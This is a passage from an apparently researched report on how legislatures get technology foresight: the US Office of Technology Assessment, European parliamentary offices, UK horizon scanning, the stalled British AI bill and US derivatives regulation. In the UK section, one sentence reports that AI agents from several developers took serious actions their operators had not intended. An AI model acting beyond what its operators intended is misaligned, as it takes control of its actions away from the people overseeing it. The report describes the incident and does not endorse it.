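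The Pentagon formally asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors", according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a critical study by the conservative Heritage Foundation. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also questioned the paper's accuracy. Gibbons sent it to three reviewers, who praised it, and he refused to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. The administration also accused OTA of exposing defence secrets, but Kunkle says this charge did not hold up.

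Carter's paper came out in April 1984, the same month as *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), the Pentagon's own study of whether the goal was feasible. This was more than a year after Reagan's speech, too late to influence the president's decision to begin. But Congress decides on defence spending every year, and the next fiscal year began in October, so members had an independent opinion some months before they had to settle the budget. An office like OTA has a better chance of influencing annual decisions than laws that pass once a decade, because a report that is too late for one year's vote can still inform the next.

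Carter could work quickly because the paper skipped most of OTA's usual safeguards, including an advisory panel and input from the parties in dispute. In March 1984, before the paper appeared, the board ordered a full assessment, which OTA published in 1985. A third study, about 900 pages long in its classified version, followed in 1988. It found that a defence could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles, and Democrats in Congress used it to argue for a smaller programme. The slower studies were more balanced, but they did not restore OTA's reputation among Republicans, many of whom remembered the episode in 1995.

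### Social Security's computers, 1994

The Social Security Administration, which pays American state pensions, planned to spend more than $1 billion over five years on new computers and networks. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had noticed problems with the plan, and Congress asked OTA for a second opinion. OTA reported in 1994 that the upgrade was technically sound but that the agency had not thought enough about how the equipment would improve its service. According to The New Atlantis, Congress used OTA's options and saved several hundred million dollars.

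This study clearly arrived in time, since the agency had not yet spent most of the money. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to OTA, because GAO had raised the alarm first. The study also did not give an early indication of anything, because OTA was checking a plan the agency had already written, with a price and a schedule.

Neither case involved new duties on private companies, which AI regulation would mostly require. OTA's 1983 study of the polygraph, or lie detector, is a closer parallel. After reviewing the existing research, OTA found no scientific support for using the test to screen staff. In 1988, relying partly on that study, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited private employers' use of polygraphs. Congress took five years to act even though it had good evidence early, so the obstacle was evidently not a lack of knowledge.

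These are also the cases people remember. Most OTA reports are not linked to any law, although some may have persuaded Congress not to pursue a bad idea, which leaves little record.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in forty years, after promising to cut Congress's own spending. OTA closed at the end of September 1995. Its supporters and critics have since given several reasons for the closure.

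Budget politics explains why the cuts came in 1995, but not why Congress closed OTA instead of shrinking it. OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. The saving was too small to matter except as a signal, but Republican leaders wanted to show that they would sacrifice a whole agency. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on OTA's board, proposed cutting the budget by about a third and moving the work to the Congressional Research Service. The House accepted a transfer at one stage, but the Senate's appropriations committee objected that it would harm the research service, and the final law closed the office. GAO lost about a third of its staff but survived.

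**Duplication.** Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill in the House, said that OTA did good work but that other agencies could do the same thing. Members had made this argument in the 1972 debate and again in 1979. The other agencies disagreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP*. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, said that for most of OTA's high-technology reports "we obviously don't have the expertise", and an official at the research service was equally doubtful. The Social Security study shows some overlap. Even so, this is the weakest of the explanations, and Congress undermined it six years later by asking GAO to start doing technology assessments.

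Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that OTA reports came out after Congress had written the laws they could have influenced. The congressional calendar supports his complaint. A committee chair must request an 18-month study in the first six months of a two-year Congress to receive it before that Congress ends, and a study requested near that deadline arrives in the final weeks, when most bills have passed or stalled. In *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary 1995), Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, admitted that reports sometimes lagged behind legislation, but said that staff issued interim findings and testified while studies were still in progress.

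Former staff add that many of their subjects were not urgent, and some studies became useful long afterwards. When anthrax arrived in the Capitol's mail in 2001, members of Congress sought out OTA's 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction. The National Academies, the private scientific body that Congress often consults, survived even though its studies also averaged about 18 months, after six to nine months of contracting.

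Many Republicans thought OTA presented liberal opinions as science, citing Kennedy's involvement and the dispute over missile defence. They rarely said publicly that this was why they wanted to close the office, so its weight is hard to judge. Congress kept funding OTA while Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, during the worst of the missile dispute, which counts against perceived bias as a full explanation.

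Erica Goldman argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. Goldman draws on the science policy scholars David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who say that advice shapes decisions only if it is credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to what the decision-maker needs at the time), and that efforts to improve one of these usually damage the others. On this view, OTA was credible and legitimate but never salient.

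The rules that made OTA neutral also gave it few clients. Only committee leaders and the board could normally commission a study, so ordinary members had little contact with the office, and the large class of newcomers elected in 1994 barely knew it existed. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. The new House leadership never formally appointed its members to OTA's board.

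"Never" is too strong, given the polygraph law and the Social Security savings. The committees that could request studies requested many, and most congressional staff surveyed called the reports useful. Goldman's federation also has a stake in the argument, because a better design could fix low demand, and the federation keeps OTA's archive and endorses a successor in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*. Still, the argument fits the record best. OTA had a modest number of powerful customers, and when an election removed many of them, few of the remaining members had a reason to defend it. Its slow reports probably made this worse.

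### Supply and demand

The supply of foresight is the stock of competent studies available to legislators. Demand depends on whether they ask for such studies, have time to absorb them, and gain anything by acting on them. An office can add to the supply fairly cheaply but has little control over demand.

What happened next suggests that demand was weak. Congress's requests to the National Academies jumped to 59 in the Congress of 1997 and 1998, from a usual 22 or so, and had fallen back to the old level by 2001 and 2002. If members had badly missed OTA, they would probably have kept asking its most obvious substitute. (They may also have found the Academies too slow or too expensive. The Congressional Research Service says the reason is unclear.)

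Members' short terms may reduce demand for advice, but so does a shortage of staff. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management, found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015. Another 2019 study, from Harvard, called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and attributed the problem to how little of the advice it could absorb. Congress could reverse the staffing decline, so the part of the delay that comes from it is not structural.

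### GAO takes over part of the work

In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment and to report by June 2002. GAO chose a subject with members' help, consulted 35 outside experts, and published *Using Biometrics for Border Security* in November 2002. Congress had passed a law that May requiring biometric identifiers in US visas by October 2004. The study came too late to inform that law, but it could still help officials and committees decide how to carry it out.

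A second assessment, on cybersecurity, followed in 2004. That year the House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for a technology assessment centre, and two bills to establish the work in law were not enacted. Congress provided $2.5 million for the work for 2008 and has otherwise directed it mostly through instructions in committee reports. From 2002 to April 2020 GAO published 16 technology assessments, fewer than OTA published in a single year once it was well established.

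GAO created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019. The team had 49 staff, and GAO planned to expand it to 70 by that autumn and eventually to between 100 and 140. The upper figure is close to OTA's old cap of 143, but the new team also audits federal science programmes, writes guides on estimating costs and runs a laboratory for new auditing methods, so only some of its staff time goes to technology assessment. GAO said the team's eventual size would depend on how much work Congress requested.

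Critics doubted that GAO, an audit agency, could do OTA's job. Auditors mostly examine what a programme has already done, as Mosher had pointed out in 1972 when opponents suggested giving the work to GAO. Others complained that GAO's reports offered few policy options. Defenders could reply that GAO has a large permanent staff and a reputation with both parties, and is much harder to abolish.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

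Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so in principle it could revive OTA by voting money and appointing a board. It did something similar with the Administrative Conference, a small body that advises on agency procedure, which it stopped funding in 1995 and restored in 2009 with $1.5 million.

In 2019 House Democrats included $6 million for OTA in a spending bill (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). The House passed the bill, but the final law left out the money. The National Academy of Public Administration did not evaluate a revival in its study that year. It recommended enlarging the GAO team and adding a small office of science advisers to help members use what they already receive. Asked why, panel member Michael McCord said that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that", and questioned whether support for a new OTA would last.

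AI has renewed the effort to replace the OTA. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn writes that lobbyists for AI companies are offering draft bills to Congress, and that Congress has too few people who can evaluate them. Bartlett made a similar complaint in 1963, but the advice now comes from the companies that Congress would regulate.

On 29 October 2026, four Democratic representatives and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act (H.R. 10946). The lead sponsor, Mark Takano, said that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

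The new office would report on scientific and technical trends of national importance and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year. It would also have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026).

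The two-week rule responds to the complaint about slowness, which has more force for AI than it did in 1995. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 32-fold during an 18-month study. Quick answers might also attract members who would never have commissioned a report. But they risk pulling the office towards the immediate questions that displaced early warning in the 1970s, and towards work that the Congressional Research Service already does. A Congressional Research Service employee told the New Atlantis that anything taking about two weeks there used to count as a "major project".

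The bill sets no budget. The most recent request, $6 million, is less than a fifth of OTA's final full-year funding in 2019 prices. Will noted that similar bills had failed in earlier Congresses and that the sponsors had about two months left to pass this one before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

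## Technology assessment and horizon scanning offices in Britain, Germany and Denmark

Britain, Germany and Denmark set up technology assessment offices for their parliaments while the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was still running. The British and German offices are still open, and the British government also set up several horizon scanning units of its own. If a lack of foresight slows legislatures down, these countries should have acted sooner than countries without such offices.

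Britain offers the clearest test of whether advice from these offices affects legislation, because it left the European Union in 2020 and can decide for itself whether to pass an AI law. Germany and Denmark are still members, and the EU now writes much of their technology law, so even a very well-advised Bundestag may have little left to decide.

### Three parliamentary offices

| Office | Size | Who chooses the topics | Typical time per study | State funding |
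|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), Britain, 1989 | Roughly a dozen staff for most of its history, plus doctoral students on placements | A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists | Three to four months for a four-page briefing | Since 1993 |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB), Germany, 1990 | About a dozen researchers, on roughly €2 million a year | The research committee, through a panel with a member from each party group | One to two years for a full report | Since 1990 |
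| Danish Board of Technology, mid-1980s | Fewer than 20 staff, on a grant of about 10 million kroner (€1.3 million) a year | Its own board, after asking the public for ideas | Several months to a year | Ended after 2011 |

Margaret Thatcher's government declined to fund POST, so a group of MPs and peers raised the money privately to set it up. Parliament took over the cost in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. By then members had been reading its briefings for more than a decade. That and its low cost probably explain its survival better than any general belief in foresight.

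A four-page note can't do what one of OTA's two-year studies did, but it can reach members while they are still considering a bill. POST has also sometimes been early, as when it published a briefing on interpretable machine learning in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The briefing deals with the difficulty of working out why an AI system produced a particular result.

Germany took much longer to agree on an office. The Christian Democrats proposed one in 1973, while in opposition, and the Bundestag opened it 17 years later. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contracts that the Bundestag renews every few years. The panel that chooses its topics normally works by consensus, so it is hard for any party to see the office as an opponent's tool, the way many Republicans came to see OTA.

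Germany's longer legislative term also helps. TAB's studies take about as long as OTA's did, but a Bundestag committee has at least the first two years of a four-year term to request one and still receive it before the term ends, compared with about six months in Congress.

In 2023 TAB completed eight projects and published five reports totalling 1,000 pages, along with ten short profiles of emerging topics. Its researchers presented results to committees six times. The full Bundestag debated its report on algorithms in digital media in February and its report on data mining in April. This is a respectable amount of attention for a dozen researchers, but few of TAB's studies have led visibly to a law. One of TAB's best-known studies, from 2010, described how quickly food, water and hospital care would fail in a long power cut. Emergency planners were still using it during the energy crisis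 of 2022, much as members of Congress went back to OTA's old reports after the anthrax attacks.

The Danish board was known for its consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens studied a subject over two weekends, questioned experts in public and wrote a joint report. The first, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards the Danish parliament decided not to fund gene technology research on animals under its new biotechnology programme. This is one of the clearest cases of an assessment changing a decision, and the decision was about a budget, as with OTA's paper on missile defence. The conference did not speed up Danish regulation, because parliament had already passed a gene technology law in 1986, one of the first in the world.

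In late 2011 a new coalition government cut the Danish Board of Technology's grant from its budget to save money. The staff turned the board into a private foundation funded by project grants. The grant was small for a state, as the Office of Technology Assessment's budget had been for Congress in 1995. One plausible reason members of parliament did not fight harder for the board is that they did not choose its topics. Its conferences served the public and won it admirers abroad, but neither group could vote on the budget.

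### The ChatGPT study, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ten weeks later, on 10 February 2023, the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB to examine it, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*. TAB delivered *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023) on 21 April, ten weeks after the request.

TAB could work this fast because it did not attempt a full assessment. Albrecht wrote a background paper on how language models work, where people might use them and what the effects could be, and TAB had already been following the technology for some time. Carter also wrote OTA's missile defence paper quickly and alone, and it damaged OTA's reputation with Republicans for a decade. Albrecht's paper carried less risk because it explained a new product, while Carter's judged a government's favourite programme.

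Five days later the committee held a public session with invited experts, using the paper as its starting point (TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*). The Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI on 24 May, with a separate list of experts and questions.

These sessions produced no German duty on AI developers. EU governments and the European Parliament were already negotiating rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT, so the Bundestag's main option was to influence the German government's position. In November 2023 that government joined France and Italy in proposing that the developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Members of the Bundestag had a competent study within five months of ChatGPT's release, but there is little sign that it brought a binding rule closer.

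### Horizon scanning in the British government

Parliamentary offices mostly answer members' questions, while horizon scanning is supposed to find questions nobody has asked yet. British officials usually start by collecting research papers, patents, news reports and expert opinions that may be early signs of change. They group these into broad "drivers", such as an ageing population or cheaper sensors, and ask specialists to rank each driver by importance and uncertainty. Officials then build a few scenarios from the drivers that rank high on both and check which current policies would fail in each one.

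When Britain's Foresight programme began in 1994, panels of scientists and business people drew on a survey of several thousand specialists to try to identify the research that would pay off for British industry. In 2002 the government relaunched the programme as a series of longer projects on particular problems, run by the chief scientific adviser's office.

Each project had a sponsoring minister, who chaired a group of the people expected to act on the results. For example, the department responsible for flood defence sponsored a study of future flooding, published in 2004. The researchers combined different paths for greenhouse gas emissions with different ways British society might develop. They estimated that annual flood damage, then about £1 billion, could be between £1.5 billion and more than £20 billion by the 2080s. The department drew on these findings in its new strategy in 2005.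 Similarly, the government published an obesity strategy in January 2008, three months after a Foresight report on the subject.

Both were successes, but they mainly affected strategies and spending, and neither quickly led to new duties on companies. The levy on sugary drinks, for example, did not start until 2018.

The British government opened the Horizon Scanning Centre in the mid-2000s to widen its search for future developments. In December 2006 the centre released about 250 short papers on possible developments over the next 50 years. One considered whether robots might eventually claim legal rights. It was popular with newspapers, but no one in government had requested it or needed it for a decision. It also would not count as a first documented warning, because it did not name any risk that a later AI law addressed.

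University of Manchester researchers evaluated Foresight in 2006 and found that its projects had informed national policy and brought together people who would not otherwise have met. Informing policy does not necessarily mean changing it, because ministers can learn from a study and still do what they had already planned.

In 2012 the cabinet secretary, Jeremy Heywood, one of Britain's most senior officials, asked Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, to review horizon scanning across government. Day's review was more critical than the previous one. He reported that departments did a good deal of scanning but coordinated it poorly, and that much of it did not reach senior people in a form they could use. The review defined horizon scanning as looking for threats and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term", so, at least on paper, British officials had a longer planning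 horizon than the politicians they served.

In response, the government set up a new programme in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and had a group of the most senior civil servants oversee it so that scans would reach people who could act on them. *Government horizon scanning* (2014), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, found that few people outside government knew the programme existed, and criticised the failure to make better use of the much more experienced Foresight team. The government merged the programme's team with Foresight that year.

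None of these reviews followed a sample of scans to see how many had changed a decision. That would have been difficult, since a successful warning may prevent the problem it describes. But after twenty years of scanning, the case for it still rested on a few good examples and the opinions of the people involved.

### Regulatory advice

In 2019 the British government announced a Regulatory Horizons Council, a small group of outside experts, to tell ministers which new technologies would need new rules. The council comes closest to a direct remedy for the pacing problem, and in one case it seems to have worked. In 2021 it advised against regulating fusion power stations like conventional nuclear plants, because their hazards are much smaller. Parliament wrote that approach into the Energy Act 2023, years before the first commercial fusion plant was expected.

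Fusion was an unusually favourable case. Ministers wanted the industry, companies wanted legal certainty, and the new law removed a burden, so the council's advice had no powerful opponents. A law that imposes costs on companies for a future public benefit is much harder to pass early, and the fusion example provides little evidence about such laws.

The Regulatory Innovation Office, which the government launched in October 2024 to help regulators approve new products faster, took over the council's work. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) describes a Regulating for Growth Bill that would give a statutory basis to "sandboxes", in which companies test products under temporarily relaxed rules. British regulatory foresight has increasingly meant removing delays for companies, which may be good policy but is a different goal from imposing duties on them sooner.

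### The AI Security Institute

The British government reacted quickly to ChatGPT, announcing £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on the large models behind such products. In October the Government Office for Science, home of the Foresight team, published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which set out five scenarios for 2030. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute.

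This time the scan reached the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who gave a speech on AI risks as the government released its papers, a few days before he hosted an international summit on the subject. He said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it made little sense to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood, and that it would first build the capacity to understand the technology. This was a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma, as long as the government was prepared to act once it knew more.

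The institute did supply knowledge. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. It had reported in May that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of this trend. Narayan passed the finding on to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). Even if it only doubled every five months, task length would grow nearly 30-fold between late 2024 and December 2026.

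The institute can test a model within weeks and study a technology's effects before it spreads. This gives it much better information about a product still in development than OTA could have given Congress.

But the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, as the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Companies do not have to show it a new model before release, tell it about incidents, or change their plans if it thinks a model is more dangerous than they do. In the October statement, Narayan said that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for the institute, which suggests that its access is not secure.

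### What happened to the AI bill

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Later that month the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). This was weaker than Labour's election promise, and the background notes to the speech listed no AI bill (Taylor Wessing, *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*).

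The British government had planned a short bill on large language models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to stay close to the new Trump administration, which opposed regulation. By June the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was planning a much broader bill that would also cover copyright, after a long dispute in Parliament over whether AI companies could train on creative work without permission. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that the broader bill would wait until the next parliamentary session, at least a year away.

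The next session opened on 13 May 2026. The government announced 37 bills, and IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) described AI legislation as conspicuously absent.

Over the summer, AI agents belonging to several developers, and one at the institute, took serious actions that their operators had not intended. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027. But Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

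Narayan's reason was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer whom Breese quotes called this an overstatement. Owners can sue over training on unlicensed work, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. The argument also doesn't cover models that foreign companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which a British AI law would mainly have to deal with.

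The government did take a narrower step. In July members had complained that a bill before Parliament on the cyber security of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, had an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to the bill to deal with AI cyber risks. If a power company used an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose penalties, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

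Ministers took about three months to go from the complaint to the clause. They could move that fast because a suitable bill was already in Parliament and the clause leaves the details for later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that consultation with industry and secondary legislation, meaning detailed rules that ministers make under an act, will follow. Smith objects that the amendment came so late that Parliament would probably have only one day to examine it. The objection is fair, and such limited scrutiny is usual when ministers use delegated powers to catch up.

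On 18 November the Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, including the lack of power to see models before release, make companies report incidents, or stop a dangerous release. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's answer on 6 December, telling the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He said that no country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried. He also rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026).

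So by December 2026, 38 months after the government's own paper on the risks of frontier AI, Britain had no general law on frontier AI, and the government had never put its promised bill before Parliament. (Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced a private bill to create an AI authority in November 2023. It passed the House of Lords but died when Parliament closed for the 2024 election. Without government support it had little chance of becoming law anyway.)

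### Why it stalled

Elections explain little of this delay. Labour had a majority of more than 150 and did not need to call an election until 2029, so it had almost a whole term to pass an unpopular law and recover from any backlash. The legislative calendar explains somewhat more, because a bill that misses one session has to wait for the next, and the first session lasted almost two years. But the cyber security bill, which was in the same King's Speech as the AI promise, faced the same calendar, and ministers introduced it in November 2025.

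Lack of knowledge does not explain the delay well either, although Sunak gave it as his reason for waiting. The institute provided the understanding he had asked for, and its findings became steadily more worrying. Ministers first said they did not know enough, then that they needed a broader bill, and then that Britain was too small to act alone.

Reynolds's reason deserves to be taken seriously, because Britain has no company building general-purpose models at the frontier and relies on American models for its cyber defences. Two government pilot programmes recently used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Losing such tools during a wave of AI-assisted attacks would be dangerous.

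It is much less clear how likely that is. Smith, who opposes the new clause, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI law, so something else must have caused its 7%. The EU has the AI Act and several other strict digital laws, and if these account for roughly the four percentage points of difference, their effect is modest. But companies might be more willing to withhold models from Britain, which is a much smaller market than the EU. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as it does for other imported products.

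Officials fear that the institute could lose early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, the Guardian reported. If the report is right, the institute, which Sunak's government set up to make good regulation possible, has become a reason not to regulate. It depends on the goodwill of the companies it studies, so ministers have something to lose by offending them. OTA and the parliamentary offices never had this problem, because they worked mostly from published research and expert advice. The committee's proposed legal right to test models would remove the dependence, if the companies kept selling in Britain.

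Reynolds's argument leads towards international rules, and Burnham's planned global code for the G20 would be a start. The committee is collecting evidence on a possible convention on AI safety in 2027. Any such agreement would need to include the United States and China, which Reynolds described as being in a race, so it seems unlikely to come sooner than a British law would have.

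## Derivatives regulation in the United States, 1994 to 2010

British ministers knew a good deal about the risks of frontier AI by 2026 and still put off a law, but the consequences of the delay are not yet known. American derivatives regulation is an older case whose outcome is known. A government auditor described the danger of derivatives in 1994, and a regulator asked about it in 1998. Congress ruled out most regulation in 2000, and in 2008 the government had to rescue a company of the kind the auditor had worried about.

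### How a credit default swap works

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of wheat. Traders buy and sell standard derivatives on exchanges, which record every trade and collect deposits against losses. Over-the-counter derivatives are private contracts between two parties, usually with a bank or another large dealer on one side, and before 2010 outsiders had very little information about them.

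A credit default swap is an over-the-counter derivative that pays out if a borrower fails to repay. Suppose a pension fund owns $10 million of a company's bonds and agrees to pay a dealer 1% of that, or $100,000, a year for five years. If the company survives, the dealer keeps the $500,000. If the company defaults and the bonds turn out to be worth 40 cents on the dollar, the dealer pays $6 million to cover the fund's loss.

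A credit default swap resembles insurance, but an insurer must hold reserves against claims, and many sellers of these swaps did not. The buyer also need not own the bonds. Nine other investors could make the same bet, and the dealer would then owe $60 million because of a default on $10 million of bonds. Many contracts also require the seller to hand over cash as soon as the bonds lose value. If the bonds fell to 80 cents on the dollar, the fund could demand about $2 million at once, although nobody had defaulted.

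The $10 million is the swap's notional amount, the sum used to calculate payments. Statistics on the size of the market usually add up notional amounts, which are far larger than the money at risk.

### The 1994 warning

The day after GAO published its study of derivatives, its head, Bowsher, told a House subcommittee that 15 large, closely linked American dealers handled much of the over-the-counter business (Bowsher 1994, *Financial Derivatives*). He said that the sudden failure of any one of them could endanger the others, including federally insured banks, and that taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue.

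Bank regulators could supervise all of a bank's financial activities, but securities regulators had limited power over the separate companies through which securities firms dealt in derivatives. The derivatives affiliates of insurance companies had "no federal oversight". Insurers' derivatives business had doubled between 1990 and 1992, while banks' had grown by 41%. Bowsher asked Congress to require federal regulation of every major dealer, beginning with these affiliates.

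Edward Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, introduced a bill that July to put unregulated dealers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It died at the end of that Congress. GAO's online record for *Financial Derivatives* (1994) lists the study's main recommendation as closed and not implemented. The six biggest securities dealers had agreed to a voluntary scheme, which did not cover insurers, and "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", Congress no longer saw the matter as urgent.

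### Born's questions and the 2000 Act

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are exchange-traded derivatives. In January 1993 it exempted most swaps from its rules. In 1998 its chair, Brooksley Born, wanted to revisit that decision, and on 7 May the agency issued a concept release, which requests comments before any rule is proposed. CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) asked, among other things, whether dealers should register, hold capital and report their trades. The agency wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind", welcomed evidence for looser as well as tighter rules, and promised that any new restriction would apply only to new contracts.

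Treasury secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt replied the same day in *Joint Statement* (1998). They expressed "grave concerns", questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction, and said they were ready to seek legislation. Their main worry was legal uncertainty. The law generally required futures to trade on an exchange, so if the CFTC decided that some swaps were futures, the losing side of a swap might argue in court that the contract was void.

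Opposition had begun before the release. *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, a history by the campaign group Public Citizen, describes a telephone call in which Lawrence Summers, a senior Treasury official, told Born of 13 bankers' objections. According to InvestmentNews, Jim Leach, the Iowa Republican who chaired the House banking committee, said that three federal bodies with more market expertise than the CFTC disagreed with it. The Treasury drafted a bill to restrain the agency. Born told the Senate that the bill would stop the CFTC from acting even in a market emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

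That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund holding derivatives with a notional amount of more than $1 trillion, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 banks and securities firms to put about $3.6 billion into the fund. Born's supporters saw this as the failure she had been asking about, while her opponents could point out that the rescue had cost taxpayers nothing.

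On 13 October the Securities Industry Association, the dealers' trade body, sent the CFTC its objections in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998). Eight days later President Clinton signed a spending bill that barred the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps until the following spring. Born left the agency in June 1999. That November a working group of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC, which by then had a new chairman, recommended exempting most financial swaps between large firms.

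The House passed an early version of the Commodity Futures Modernization Act by 377 votes to 4 in October 2000, and Congress passed the final text in December as part of a spending bill. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, calls it the most significant change to the commodity trading law in 25 years. The Act also pre-empted state gambling laws, which might otherwise have applied to people who bought credit default swaps on bonds they did not own.

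The best figures on the market's size come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks and collects statistics from large dealers.

| Event | Nearest BIS survey | Notional amount | Gross market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's warning, May 1994 | March 1995 | About $48 trillion | About $2.2 trillion |
| Concept release, May 1998 | June 1998 | $70 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
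| 2000 Act, December 2000 | December 2000 | About $95 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| AIG rescue, September 2008 | June 2008 | About $673 trillion | About $20 trillion |
| Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | June 2010 | $583 trillion | $25 trillion |

Gross market value, the cost of replacing every contract at that day's prices, is a better guide to the money involved. The unadjusted figures understate the rise from 1995 to 1998, which BIS's *The global OTC derivatives market at end-June 1998* (1998) puts at about 130% after adjusting for exchange rates and a change in reporting.

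When Congress passed the 2000 Act, the over-the-counter derivatives market was growing slowly and consisted mostly of interest rate and currency contracts. BIS's *The global OTC derivatives market at end-June 2001* shows that it grew only 5% in the first half of 2001. American commercial banks held $129 billion of credit derivatives in mid-1998, less than half of 1% of their total derivatives, according to *Notional Amount of Derivatives Increased to Record $28 Trillion In 2nd Quarter* (1998), a release from the OCC, the main US bank regulator. The BIS survey still did not count credit derivatives separately at the end of 2000. By the end of 2007, credit default swaps alone had reached about $58 trillion.

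Bowsher identified large, linked dealers with unsupervised affiliates, which turned out to be a good description of the insurer American International Group (AIG), but he did not foresee the product that later caused the trouble.

### AIG

AIG was the world's largest insurer by assets. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011) describes how a little-known London division, AIG Financial Products, used its parent's excellent credit rating to sell derivatives. The division sold credit default swaps on securities made from risky mortgages. When those securities lost value and the rating agencies downgraded AIG in September 2008, buyers of the swaps demanded cash that AIG did not have. On 16 September, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress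 set up in 2009 to find the causes of the crisis.

By 2008 AIG had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, because it owned a small savings bank. The office could examine AIG's derivatives unit but failed to stop what the unit was doing. If Congress had followed GAO's advice in 1994, the supervisor it chose might have been no better.

### Failing to foresee and deciding not to act

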